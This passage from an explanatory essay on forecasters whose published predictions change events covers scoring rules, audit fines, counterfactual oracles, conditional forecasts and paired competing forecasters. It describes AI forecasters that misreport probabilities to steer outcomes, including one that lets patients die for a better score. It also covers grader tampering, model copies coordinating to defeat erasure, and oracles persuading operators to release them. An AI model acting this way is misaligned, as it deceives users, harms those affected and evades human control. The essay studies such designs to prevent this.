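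When that condition fails, retraining can go wrong in two ways. In the intensive care example, the forecast never settles. A forecast of 90% mortality leads to extra care, which lowers mortality to 20%. The model is then retrained to forecast 20%, the extra care stops, and mortality returns to 90%. In the newspaper example, the forecast does settle, but its final value depends on where it starts. It falls to 10% if it starts just below 60%, and climbs to 90% if it starts just above. An arbitrary first forecast can therefore decide whether the bank fails, even though retraining doesn't favor predictable outcomes.

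Much of the research on performative prediction treats the optimal model as the goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest possible loss, though they treat the stable model as easier to find and check. Preferring the optimal model makes sense for a lender that wants to minimize losses on its loans. But a forecaster whose readers want to know the chance of a shortage gets the lower loss by misleading them. For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts.

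Training can lead to either the stable forecast or the optimal one, depending on whether the algorithm treats outcomes as independent of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes 12.5% and its developer then trains it on what happened. Ordinary supervised learning takes each recorded outcome as given and moves the forecast closer to it. Since shortages follow 23.75% of the time, the average update raises the forecast. The updates average to zero only at 28.6%, the stable forecast.

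A policy-gradient method instead samples various reports and makes the ones that scored well more likely. If the forecaster sometimes publishes 12.5% and sometimes 28.6%, the 12.5% report earns the better average score, so training reinforces it. GRPO, the algorithm used to train several of the forecasters described earlier, is a policy-gradient method, so it could reward influence if developers scored each published forecast against the outcome that followed.

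A calibrator can have the same effect as retraining, but only if the forecaster doesn't adapt. A calibrator fitted to the petrol forecasts would change 12.5% to 23.75%. Publishing the corrected number would raise the true chance to 27.1%, and repeated fitting would move the forecast towards 28.6%. But if the forecaster's reward depends on the corrected number, the forecaster can lower its raw report until the published forecast is 12.5% again.

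Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in a prediction market also ends up close to a self-fulfilling forecast if each trader is small, because no single trader can move the outcome enough to profit from doing so. The result does not cover a market dominated by one AI.

### Fines for misreporting

An employer could investigate suspicious forecasts and punish false ones instead of changing the scoring rule. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this by subtracting an expected fine from the forecaster's score. In the model, a forecast moves the event's probability from its initial value, p₀, part of the way towards the forecast. The chance that an audit exposes a false forecast grows with the square of the forecast's distance from p₀. If p₀ is 28.6% and the forecast moves the probability 30% of the way, the model gives exactly the petrol example.

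With the Brier score and a fine of size c, the best report, as long as it lies between 0 and 1, is

p = p₀ + 0.3(2p₀ − 1)/(2c + 0.8).

| Fine for a failed audit | Best-scoring report | True chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 23.75% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 28.2% |
| 20 | 28.3% | 28.5% |

A fine of 1, the worst possible Brier score, removes most of the error in the report. But Chan proves that under a strictly proper rule, no finite fine makes the honest report exactly optimal unless p₀ is 0%, 50% or 100%. A small lie carries an even smaller expected fine, so the forecaster still gains from it.

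Chan's solution is to drop the accuracy score and pay the forecaster a fixed amount, so that only the fine depends on its report. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, like a salaried employee who loses money if an inspection finds false figures.

The scheme assumes that an auditor can tell how far a report is from the true probability. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one. An employer who already knew the true probability wouldn't need the forecaster. For a financial institution, the audit might examine internal documents. For an AI, Chan leaves open how to impose the penalty. Developers can easily subtract points during training, but they would need evidence of what the model believed. The activation probes discussed earlier might provide some, though a gap between a probe's estimate and a stated forecast doesn't by itself prove a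 lie. Chan also assumes that the forecaster already knows the probability. If it doesn't, a fixed payment gives it no reason to look for better evidence.

Chan's standard of honesty causes another difficulty because it defines the honest forecast as the probability before any forecast is published. In the petrol example, that is also the self-fulfilling forecast, but in Chan's second model it isn't. There, a confident election forecast leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home, which makes the race closer. A candidate who starts with a 90% chance would win only 64% of the time after a forecast of 90%. The self-fulfilling forecast is about 78%. An audit that penalised every departure from 90% would therefore require a forecast that becomes wrong once it is published.

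### Where a steering forecaster could come from

All of this assumes that the forecaster accounts for its own influence when seeking the best score. Training may not produce such a forecaster, mainly because developers usually train on past events, which no report can change. For those events, f′(p) is zero in the condition for the best report, so gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error, can't reward the model for influencing outcomes.

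Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could still exploit its influence. The most direct is search, in which a system considers many possible reports, predicts how people would react to each, and publishes the one with the best expected score. In the petrol example, it would arrive at 12.5% without any training on shortages. A developer could build such a search deliberately, or a model could learn to search because doing so helps with other tasks. Search leads to exploitation only if the system evaluates each report against the world that would follow it. A system that first estimates the probability and then looks for the best report of that estimate gains nothing by lying.

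Current language models may not be able to do the first kind of search unaided. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, models often failed to find the report with the highest payoff when they had to calculate the payoffs themselves. Finding the 12.5% report is harder because it also requires a good estimate of how the public will react. Future models will probably overcome both difficulties.

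Selection among models can also favor systems that influence outcomes, even if none of the models plans to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change the data they will later receive. For example, a recommendation service can change its users' tastes or drive some users away, leaving an audience that is easier to please. They created simple scenarios to test which training setups lead a system to improve its performance this way, with the aim of preventing it where it is undesirable.

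Krueger and colleagues looked in particular at population-based training, which trains several models side by side. In their description, it ranks the models by performance at regular intervals and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learned parameters and settings such as the learning rate. The copying step can therefore favour a model that changes its own data, even if the training between copying steps does not reward any model for doing so.

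Suppose ten forecasters each serve a different country, and every country reacts to forecasts in the same way. Two happen to announce 12.5% and the others 28.6%. If the scores are precise enough, the two will rank first, and the procedure will replace two of the others with copies of them. After four rounds, all ten announce 12.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an automated search over learning algorithms would have a similar effect if it judged the algorithms by their total score while their forecasts were influencing events. Hudson gives economic competition as another example, in which customers drop the forecasters with worse records.

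Chance slows this kind of selection. In the petrol example, the expected Brier scores of the two reports differ by only 0.010, while individual scores vary much more. Each forecaster would need to answer about 5,200 independent questions before the expected gap was twice its standard error, and a tournament such as the Metaculus Cup has about fifty. In the example of the company raising money, where the forecast almost determines the result, about 18 questions would be enough. Selection is therefore a danger mainly where forecasts strongly influence outcomes or where an operator compares forecasters over very many questions.

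Selecting forecasters by score can also favour those that are merely naive. If the chance of a shortage is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, a model that ignores its own influence will announce 20%. That announcement raises the true chance to 26%, and the model's expected Brier score is 0.196, which is better than the honest forecaster's 0.204. A developer who keeps the version with the best live score may therefore discard the only one whose published forecasts are accurate.

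Ordinary training could also produce strategic forecasts through generalisation from historical data. On past questions, "report what you believe" and "report whatever will score best" give the same forecast, so a model could learn either rule and get the same training scores. The rules lead to different forecasts only after deployment, when one leads to 28.6% and the other to 12.5%. Because past outcomes are fixed, training doesn't reward the second rule over the first, but it may not remove it either. Oesterheld and colleagues think a model trained purely on historical data may never learn to take its own effect into account, but they also warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new questions from the one its training rewarded.

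Developers could test whether a model aims for accuracy or for the best score by giving it a question in which the forecast will affect the outcome and stating the reaction function in the prompt. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p, a model that tries to be accurate should answer 28.6% under every scoring rule. A model that maximises its score should answer 12.5% when told that the Brier score applies and 19% when told that the log score applies. Because the prompt spells out the incentive, the model may behave differently when it has to discover the incentive itself.

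## Scoring only the forecasts nobody read: the counterfactual oracle

A forecaster can improve its score by playing down a petrol shortage only because drivers read the forecast before the outcome is settled. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed preventing this by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. They call the design a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if no one saw its answer.

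The counterfactual oracle is designed for the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position would give the answer that gets it released. The counterfactual oracle's reward is meant to make such an answer worthless to it.

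### How erasure works

The oracle answers a question, and a random draw then decides whether to erase the answer. If the answer is kept, as it usually is, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operator shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. If the answer is erased, no person ever sees it, but an automatic grader keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

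Let p be the forecast, y the outcome and S the score, with higher scores better. Let I be 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I · S(p, y).

If erasure has probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected score in the erased cases. In those cases nobody has read p, so the event has the same probability, q₀, whatever p was. With the Brier score (sign reversed), the expected reward is

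−ε · [(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)].

The forecast appears only in the first square, so the best report is q₀, which doesn't depend on the reaction function f. A manipulative answer can still change the world when people read it, but the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero in that case.

In the petrol example, the chance of a shortage is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, so the counterfactual oracle reports 20%. Reporting 12.5%, the best answer when forecasts that people read are scored, would worsen its expected Brier score by about 0.006.

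The design doesn't need a reward function. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that a plain sequence predictor can work the same way. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes erasure in machine-learning terms as picking a question at random to be a training example after the model has answered it. The model can't tell which questions will be picked, so it has no basis for answering them differently from the rest.

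### Learning from one answer in a hundred

With an erasure rate of 1%, an operator gets about one scored answer for every 100 questions. *Future-as-Label* trained its forecaster on 5,120 questions. Getting that many scored answers would require about 512,000 questions, or 14 years at 100 questions a day. If each outcome takes a year to arrive, users at that rate will have read about 36,000 answers before the model learns from any of them. An operator with only 1,000 questions a year would get about ten scored answers. Even if all ten were forecasts of 70%, chance alone would typically move the observed frequency by about 14 points.

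Raising the erasure rate to 10% would speed up learning tenfold, but users would lose one answer in ten. It is more practical to train on past events first and then use erased answers to keep the model up to date. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the two kinds of training may have different effects. On past events, "predict what will happen" and "predict what would happen if nobody read this" give identical forecasts, so a model could learn either. Erased answers separate the two, because a forecast that assumes people will read it is scored against what happens when nobody does. Bengio and colleagues take a broader approach, consequence-invariant training, which keeps the effects of deployed forecasts out of every training signal.

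### A forecast for a different world

For some questions, users want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the intensive care example, where extra care cuts a patient's risk of dying from 90% to 20%, scoring the forecasts that doctors read favoured a forecast just low enough that doctors would withhold the care. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 90%, because patients whose forecasts are erased don't get the care. Doctors who read that forecast would provide it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about risks want predictions that their precautions will falsify.

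Out of 1,000 such patients, erasure would deny about ten their forecast, and nine of those ten would die, rather than two. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the imagined world that the system uses to choose its answer, so every real user gets a forecast. But the operator then has no real erased cases to check the system's picture of that world against.

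Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example where a forecast that assumes nobody will read it misleads the people who do. A founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, though 80% would be unstable. Suppose the chance is 30% if nobody hears a forecast. The counterfactual oracle then gives 30%, which discourages some investors and lowers the chance below 30%.

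Heitzig objects that the oracle's answer assumes nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that this is false. The assumption holds in the 1% of cases where the answer goes unread, but no reader is ever in one of those cases. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast therefore describes a different situation from the one they are in. Armstrong had conceded something similar in *Contest* (2019), where he offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle and warned that the answers might not mean anything real to users.

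The objection applies strongly to the founder's case but only weakly to the doctors', because the doctors need to know what happens if they do nothing. A reader who knows how people react to forecasts can also correct for those reactions. A government that knew how drivers would respond to each forecast could calculate that 28.6% is the one that stays true once published. But people's reactions are usually the hardest thing to know. Heitzig's own proposal is to report a set of probabilities, which for the petrol shortage would run from 20%, the forecast if nobody reads it, to the self-fulfilling 28.6%.

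Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment to measure the difference between outcomes when predictions were read and when they weren't. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of its unread value plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased unread, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if the prediction went unread, it learned to predict 6, but the company earned 7.8 when that prediction was published. A published prediction would have been correct only at 10.5.

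This appears to be the only published test of the design, and nobody seems to have built a counterfactual oracle from a language model. The experiment doesn't test the safety claim, because a network whose only input was which company to predict couldn't have worked out how to manipulate investors.

Users can get more from the design by choosing what happens when the draw erases an answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors give the treatment in the erased cases, because otherwise the grader has no result to check. In *Contest*, Armstrong suggests a way to choose among research teams. The funder commits to backing two random teams for a year if the draw erases the answer, then asks which team would most consistently beat the others.

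According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best entries for this design asked the oracle what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai, who won the prize for this design, proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, over some future period. In the erased cases, the researchers write their posts unaided and the grader compares them with the prediction. Heitzig's objection matters little here, because the user wants to see the unaided work early.

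### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's companion design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of harmless ones. In their example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has n companies and the chosen one finishes in place r, the reward is

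(n − r)/(n − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The oracle can't write a persuasive message, because the name of a company is all it can send.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can tell people, but the oracle still has an incentive to choose an answer for its effect on the outcome. Suppose the petrol forecaster may answer only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and its Brier score, where lower is better, counts the answers that drivers read. The permitted answer closest to the truth once published is 30%, which has an expected score of 0.206. Reporting 10% has an expected score of 0.194, so the oracle reports 10%, although the true chance is then 23%.

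Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. For research funding, they suggest backing the project the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick does. An operator could also combine the designs by having the oracle choose answers from a short list, then erasing some of its choices unread and scoring only those.

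The size of the list matters because short answers can combine into a longer message. Suppose the operator trusts any message of up to five bits, enough for 32 answers, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of a ten-bit reply. But if the operator can score them only after reading both halves, each could send half of a dangerous message and collect its reward when the whole message gets them released. The operator can prevent this by checking and scoring the first half before running the second oracle.

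### Influence that erasure does not block

The erasure proof assumes that the oracle can't affect the grader. In the comments on Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that the grader is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so a system optimizing for a high score might tamper with it. Dai replied that a stored answer and a simple measure of distance leave much less to attack than a human reader does. But he conceded that a deeper problem remains, because training scores can't be used to distinguish a model whose goal is an accurate answer from one whose goal is a small recorded error. The two behave identically until tampering becomes possible.

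The proof also covers only one question at a time. If the oracle's objective included later scores, it could use an answer that people do read to make next month's events more predictable, and so score better on that month's erased questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude this by requiring that the objective include only the current question. Evan Hubinger, another commenter on Dai's post, noted that population-based training would directly reward such planning, because it keeps the models that do well over many questions. He thought a model might also learn to plan ahead under ordinary training. Dai doubted this, since updates based on the current question's error should gradually remove the habit.

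Even when nobody reads the oracle's answer, people can read other forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators never to put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to create a similar problem by asking the same question repeatedly in different words. If a government asks about the shortage every week and erases one forecast, drivers will still have the forecast from the week before.

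Rival companies create the same problem without anyone breaking the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the influence of its own forecast but accounts for people reading the other's. In the petrol example, if one oracle forecasts 20%, the other's best forecast is 26%. The first oracle's best forecast is then 27.8%, and the two continue adjusting until both reach 28.6%. This is harmless when there is only one self-fulfilling forecast, but the bank example had three, so where the two oracles settle could decide whether the bank survives.

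Copies of one model can do more damage if each reasons that the other will give the same answer it does. Each copy then treats its choice of p as a choice of what drivers will read, even when the draw erases its own answer. Its best report is therefore 12.5%, the same as when the forecasts drivers read are scored. Erasure then makes no difference, even though neither copy has sent the other a message.

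| Petrol forecast | Oracle's answer | Chance of a shortage after drivers read it |
|---|---|---|
| One oracle, scored on read answers | 12.5% | 23.75% |
| One oracle, scored on erased answers | 20% | 26% |
| Two oracles, each taking the other's answer as given | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Two copies, each assuming that the other matches it | 12.5% | 23.75% |
| Two copies, each assuming that the other says 20% | 26% | 27.8% |

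The last row follows a remedy proposed on the Alignment Forum, in which each oracle must assume that its copies give a fixed default answer. The oracle then has no reason to steer, but its forecast is slightly wrong because the copies don't give that answer.

A commenter on Dai's post proposed another remedy, in which all operators share one random draw that determines whether every oracle's answer to a question is erased. If two oracles used separate draws, each with a 1% chance of erasure, both answers would be erased only once in 10,000 questions on average. Sharing a draw would require competitors to cooperate, and several companies already sell AI forecasts. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) likewise doubts that an oracle could be "singular and isolated", since building one would be evidence that others can exist.

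The contest also awarded $150 to a commenter called cousin_it for pointing out a more speculative flaw. In the world where nobody reads the forecast, a dangerous AI might arise before the outcome is known and make the forecast come true. In exchange, the oracle would include a message in the forecast that helps such an AI arise in the world where people read it. If forecasts cover overlapping periods, a chain of oracles could pass the message back from the distant future. The bargain requires an AI that will make a sacrifice in its own world for a benefit in another. It also requires a forecast with room for a message, and a single rounded percentage has very little.

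One precaution against the chain, proposed in the discussion of *Contest*, is to stop using oracles after any erasure until the date the erased forecast was about. With a 1% erasure rate, operators who ask one question a day about the next day would pause for one day about every hundred days. Operators who ask 100 questions a day about the next year would see the first erasure after about a day, and would then have to stop for a year before getting another day or so of use.

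## Forecasting the result of each possible decision: paired forecasters in competition

A counterfactual oracle can't gain by influencing events, because its operator scores only the forecasts that nobody reads. Operators could instead change the question and let people read every forecast. A forecast of a patient's death usually affects the patient only through what doctors do about it. A hospital could therefore ask, for each treatment, how likely the patient is to survive if doctors choose it. Hudson suggests such conditional forecasts because they take the decision as given, and forecasts affect the outcome through that decision.

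Forecasting the result of each possible decision solves one problem in the intensive care example, where no single forecast could be correct. A forecast of a 90% risk of dying without extra care and a 20% risk with it is correct whatever the doctors decide.

### When conditioning removes the influence

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when this approach succeeds. The forecast must be conditional on a separating covariate, meaning a variable that carries all of the forecast's influence on the outcome. If F is the forecast, A the covariate and Y the outcome, then

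P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that someone issues the forecast F. Once A is known, changing the forecast no longer changes the outcome's probability. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when A separates the forecast from the outcome.

In their example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. Every unconditional forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right, and retraining on new data doesn't change it.

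A forecast may affect the outcome even when the treatment stays the same. If patients who read a 5% forecast lose hope and stop eating, the forecast affects their survival. Hidden differences between patients can also link the forecast to the outcome. If a pessimistic forecast leads doctors to reserve a treatment for their strongest patients, survival among those who receive it rises, although the treatment works no better than before.

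The covariate can also be the combined result of many people's decisions. For example, a newspaper could forecast the chance that a bank will fail at each possible level of withdrawals. But depositors mainly want to know how many other people will withdraw, which such a forecast doesn't predict.

### A false forecast that goes unscored

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to forecast a patient's chance of survival under each of two treatments, then gives the treatment with the better forecast. The true chance is 70% with treatment A and 5% with treatment B. If the AI reports both chances honestly, the hospital chooses A, and the AI's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it reports 0% for A and 5% for B, the hospital chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

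The hospital never gives anyone treatment A, so it never tests the lie about it. Its records contain only forecasts of 5% survival, and 5% of those patients survive, so the recorded forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 survive, when 700 would have survived with treatment A.

The AI gains from this kind of lie only when the better treatment has the less predictable result. If the true chances were 95% and 60%, honest reporting would also give the AI the better score. In the intensive care example, the result is more predictable without extra care, so the AI would claim that extra care raises the risk of death above 90%.

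Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't give a higher reward for survival than for death.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for decision-makers who may react to forecasts in other ways. Even with a separating covariate, ordinary scoring rules such as the Brier score can reward a false forecast for the option that the decision-maker takes. Suppose treatment B is cheap, and the hospital must try it whenever its forecast chance of success is at least 15%. An honest forecast of 5% leads to A, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A forecast of 15% leads to B, with an expected score of about 0.058 ((0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.0475). The AI therefore triples its estimate for B, even though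 the hospital will score that forecast.

### Choosing at random

Economists encountered this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed. A decision market has one prediction market for each option. The decision-maker chooses the option with the best price and cancels the bets on the others. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market prices imply a 60% chance that developer A would finish on time and an 80% chance that developer B would. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%.

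The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, and this expert can improve only the forecast about A. If the expert trades honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast. Unlike a single forecaster, who wants the most predictable option to be chosen, a trader wants the option that the market is most wrong about.

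Chen and colleagues solve both problems by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. If the hospital gives treatment a with probability dₐ and the forecaster's Brier score for it is Sₐ, the expected penalty is

Σ dₐ · (Sₐ/dₐ) = Σ Sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them and does best by forecasting honestly for every treatment. The table shows the AI's expected penalty if the hospital gives the treatment with the worse forecast to 5% of patients.

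| How the hospital chooses and scores | Honest | Reports 0% for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best forecast | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 5% random, ordinary score | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5% random, score divided by the probability | 0.26 | 0.75 |

Randomness without the division doesn't remove the incentive in this example, because the hospital would test the lie too rarely.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the market can give a strict incentive for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision-maker will never take, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report.

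With 5% randomness, more than thirty additional patients in every thousand would die. Reducing the randomness to 0.1% would save nearly all of them, but the penalty for a bad forecast about B could then be 1,000 times the ordinary one. A market operator's largest possible loss therefore grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero. If the largest payment is $1,000 before it is divided by the option's chance, and the budget is $20,000, each option needs at least a 5% chance, so the operator can't afford a market on more than twenty options. Hudson adds that an AI would need vast amounts of training data to learn from choices that almost never happen.

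Forecasters also have to believe that the random choice is real. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that they don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that it could select any option. Chen and colleagues doubt that managers would ever hire the slower developer because of a random draw. The doubt is stronger for disastrous options. If everyone knows that officials would never take an option forecast to kill thousands, a forecaster can rule out any option by making that forecast.

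### Paying for good outcomes

A hospital that knows what it wants could reward the AI for results instead. If the AI earns 1 point when the patient survives, it earns 0.7 on average by being honest and 0.05 by lying about A. Such rewards, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analysed in 2020, lead the AI to recommend the best treatment. They don't lead it to report that treatment's true chance of success, because a forecast of 40% for A would result in the same choice and the same reward.

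Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy and prove that it makes the AI report the right probability for the chosen treatment. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in average results between any two treatments, because otherwise the AI might again prefer the more predictable one. In the example this difference is 0.65, so a bonus worth up to 0.5 points is small enough. If survival differed by only one percentage point, the bonus could be worth at most 0.01 points, and the AI would lose no more than 0.0001 points for a ten-percentage-point error in its forecast.

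Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they want precisely enough to reward an AI for it. An AI rewarded for good outcomes might also change people's preferences or interfere with how they report them.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Under Hudson's joint scoring rules, two AIs each forecast the result of every option, and the decision-maker then picks one. Each AI's score is its own accuracy score minus the other's, counting only their forecasts for the chosen option. The decision-maker doesn't have to choose at random or reward the AIs based on the outcome.

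Let q be the true chance of survival under the chosen treatment, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts for it. With the Brier score, the first AI's expected penalty is

[(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)².

The uncertainty q(1 − q), which gave a single forecaster a reason to prefer predictable treatments, is the same for both AIs and cancels. If the second AI is honest, p₂ equals q for every treatment, and the first AI's expected penalty is (p₁ − q)². Whichever treatment the hospital chooses, this penalty can't fall below zero, and it is zero if the first AI is honest. The same holds for the second AI, so neither can gain by lying while the other is honest.

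This doesn't yet rule out both AIs lying. Hudson therefore has the decision-maker use the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then choose the option that looks best. In the table, both AIs report 5% for B.

| First AI's forecast for A | Second AI's forecast for A | Treatment chosen | First AI's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | A | 0 |
| 0% | 70% | A | +0.49 |
| 70% | 0% | A | −0.49 |
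| 0% | 0% | B | 0 |

If both AIs report 0% for A, either can gain 0.49 by telling the truth, so the arrangement isn't stable. If the hospital used the less favourable forecast instead, one honest AI couldn't get A chosen, and both could go on lying.

An AI could try to get B chosen by exaggerating B's benefits. A forecast of 80% for B would exceed the 70% for A, but the AI would then lose 0.56 to an honest rival.

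In Hudson's general proof, each AI can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other. The two scores always add up to zero, so in any equilibrium (a set of reports that neither AI can improve on alone) both expect zero. If the decision-maker chose an overrated option, one of the AIs could forecast it honestly without changing the choice and score above zero, which contradicts equilibrium. If an AI underrated the best option, the other could forecast it honestly, get it chosen, and again score above zero. In every equilibrium, therefore, the decision-maker takes the best option, and both AIs forecast it honestly.

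Decision-makers who do not want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two instead. Hudson proves that this also works with two AIs if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition, which holds for anyone who maximises expected benefit. With three AIs, averaging can fail. Suppose treatment A has a 70% chance of success and a third treatment, C, has 60%, but all three AIs report 0% for A and 60% for C. Even if one AI switched to 100% for A and 0% for C, the averages would be 33% and 40%, so the hospital would still choose C. Two AIs acting together could get A chosen and gain at the third's expense. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of AIs if they can cooperate in this way.

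Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule works for every set of preferences a decision-maker might have only if each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, plus an optional amount that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. Ordinary competition between AI companies, for example, doesn't follow this rule, because customers may reward the leading company much more than the one just behind it. However, the theorem doesn't exclude asymmetric rules such as payment for survival.

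### Forecasts for the options not taken

The mechanism gives the AIs only a weak incentive to be honest about options the decision-maker rejects. Neither AI gains by lying about them, but small lies aren't penalized. Larger lies are risky if the rejected option is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose one AI reports 0% for treatment C, whose true chance is 60%. The other AI can forecast 71%, which gets C chosen over A, and gain about 0.35 because its forecast is only eleven points off while its rival's is sixty points off. Under the Brier score, an AI avoids this risk only if its forecast for C is between about 50% and 70%.

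An AI could safely report anything from 0% to 70% for treatment B, because the other AI would have to exaggerate by more than 65 points to get B chosen. The chosen treatment's forecast is therefore trustworthy in theory, but the other forecasts may badly misstate how much worse the alternatives are. This matters if a hospital later runs out of treatment A or uses the forecasts to train another system.

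Hudson offers two remedies. In the first, the decision-maker takes any option on which the AIs disagree, and takes the best option only if they agree on everything. This makes full honesty strictly optimal, but if the AIs' forecasts differ even slightly by accident, the hospital may give someone treatment B. The second remedy is safer: the decision-maker chooses at random among only the acceptable options, such as A and C. The competition then rewards honesty about both, and the decision-maker never has to use B or divide scores by exact probabilities.

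### Searching many options

The original problem returns when options are too broad. If a hospital asks only whether to operate, the forecast can still influence the choice of surgeon and technique. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about restaurants without specifying a dish, and whom a pessimistic forecast might lead to order something cheap. Decision-makers should therefore describe options in detail, but the number of possible combinations of details grows quickly.

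Hudson proposes splitting the options in half. The AIs forecast what would happen if the decision-maker continued the search in each half, and the decision-maker keeps the half with the better forecast, repeating this until one option remains. With 1,024 options, this takes ten rounds. Each forecast can influence later rounds, but Hudson proves that the AIs still have an incentive to be honest. In the last round, they compare two options and honestly report the better one. In the round before, they can therefore work out which option each half would lead to, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

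In a faster version, an AI first predicts which option the search would select, and that option is then compared with all the rest together. If the AI is right, one comparison is enough. Both versions assume that the forecasters can predict the whole remaining search, which is hard for present systems when there are thousands of options.

### Experiments with artificial decisions

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The decision-maker had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with more favorable forecasts. The training algorithm could adjust a forecast based on how it affected the decision, which directly rewarded manipulation.

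Ordinary training gave the most accurate forecasts for the actions taken, but only because the model steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. The model's accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. At that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving, whereas with competitive training they kept improving. The difference in results was statistically significant.

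Competitive training needed only one model. In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. Both versions did about equally well.

A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared competitive training with a simpler method, which prevents the algorithm from rewarding effects on the decision and resembles training on past events. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as the simpler method, since the two update the model in nearly the same way. Competition with dropout removed more of the manipulation, and did so faster. Hudson's 2024 paper suggested that the decision-maker trying a wider range of actions caused this improvement. The 2025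 version suggests that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen. Neither version tests its explanation.

The results hardly changed when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score instead of the log score, or trained the model on historical data first. But the simulated decision-maker always chose partly at random, so the experiments don't directly test the theorem's main claim, that competition works even when the decision-maker always takes the best option. They also used small networks that can't plan. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a language model that forecasts real events.

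### Unequal information and collusion

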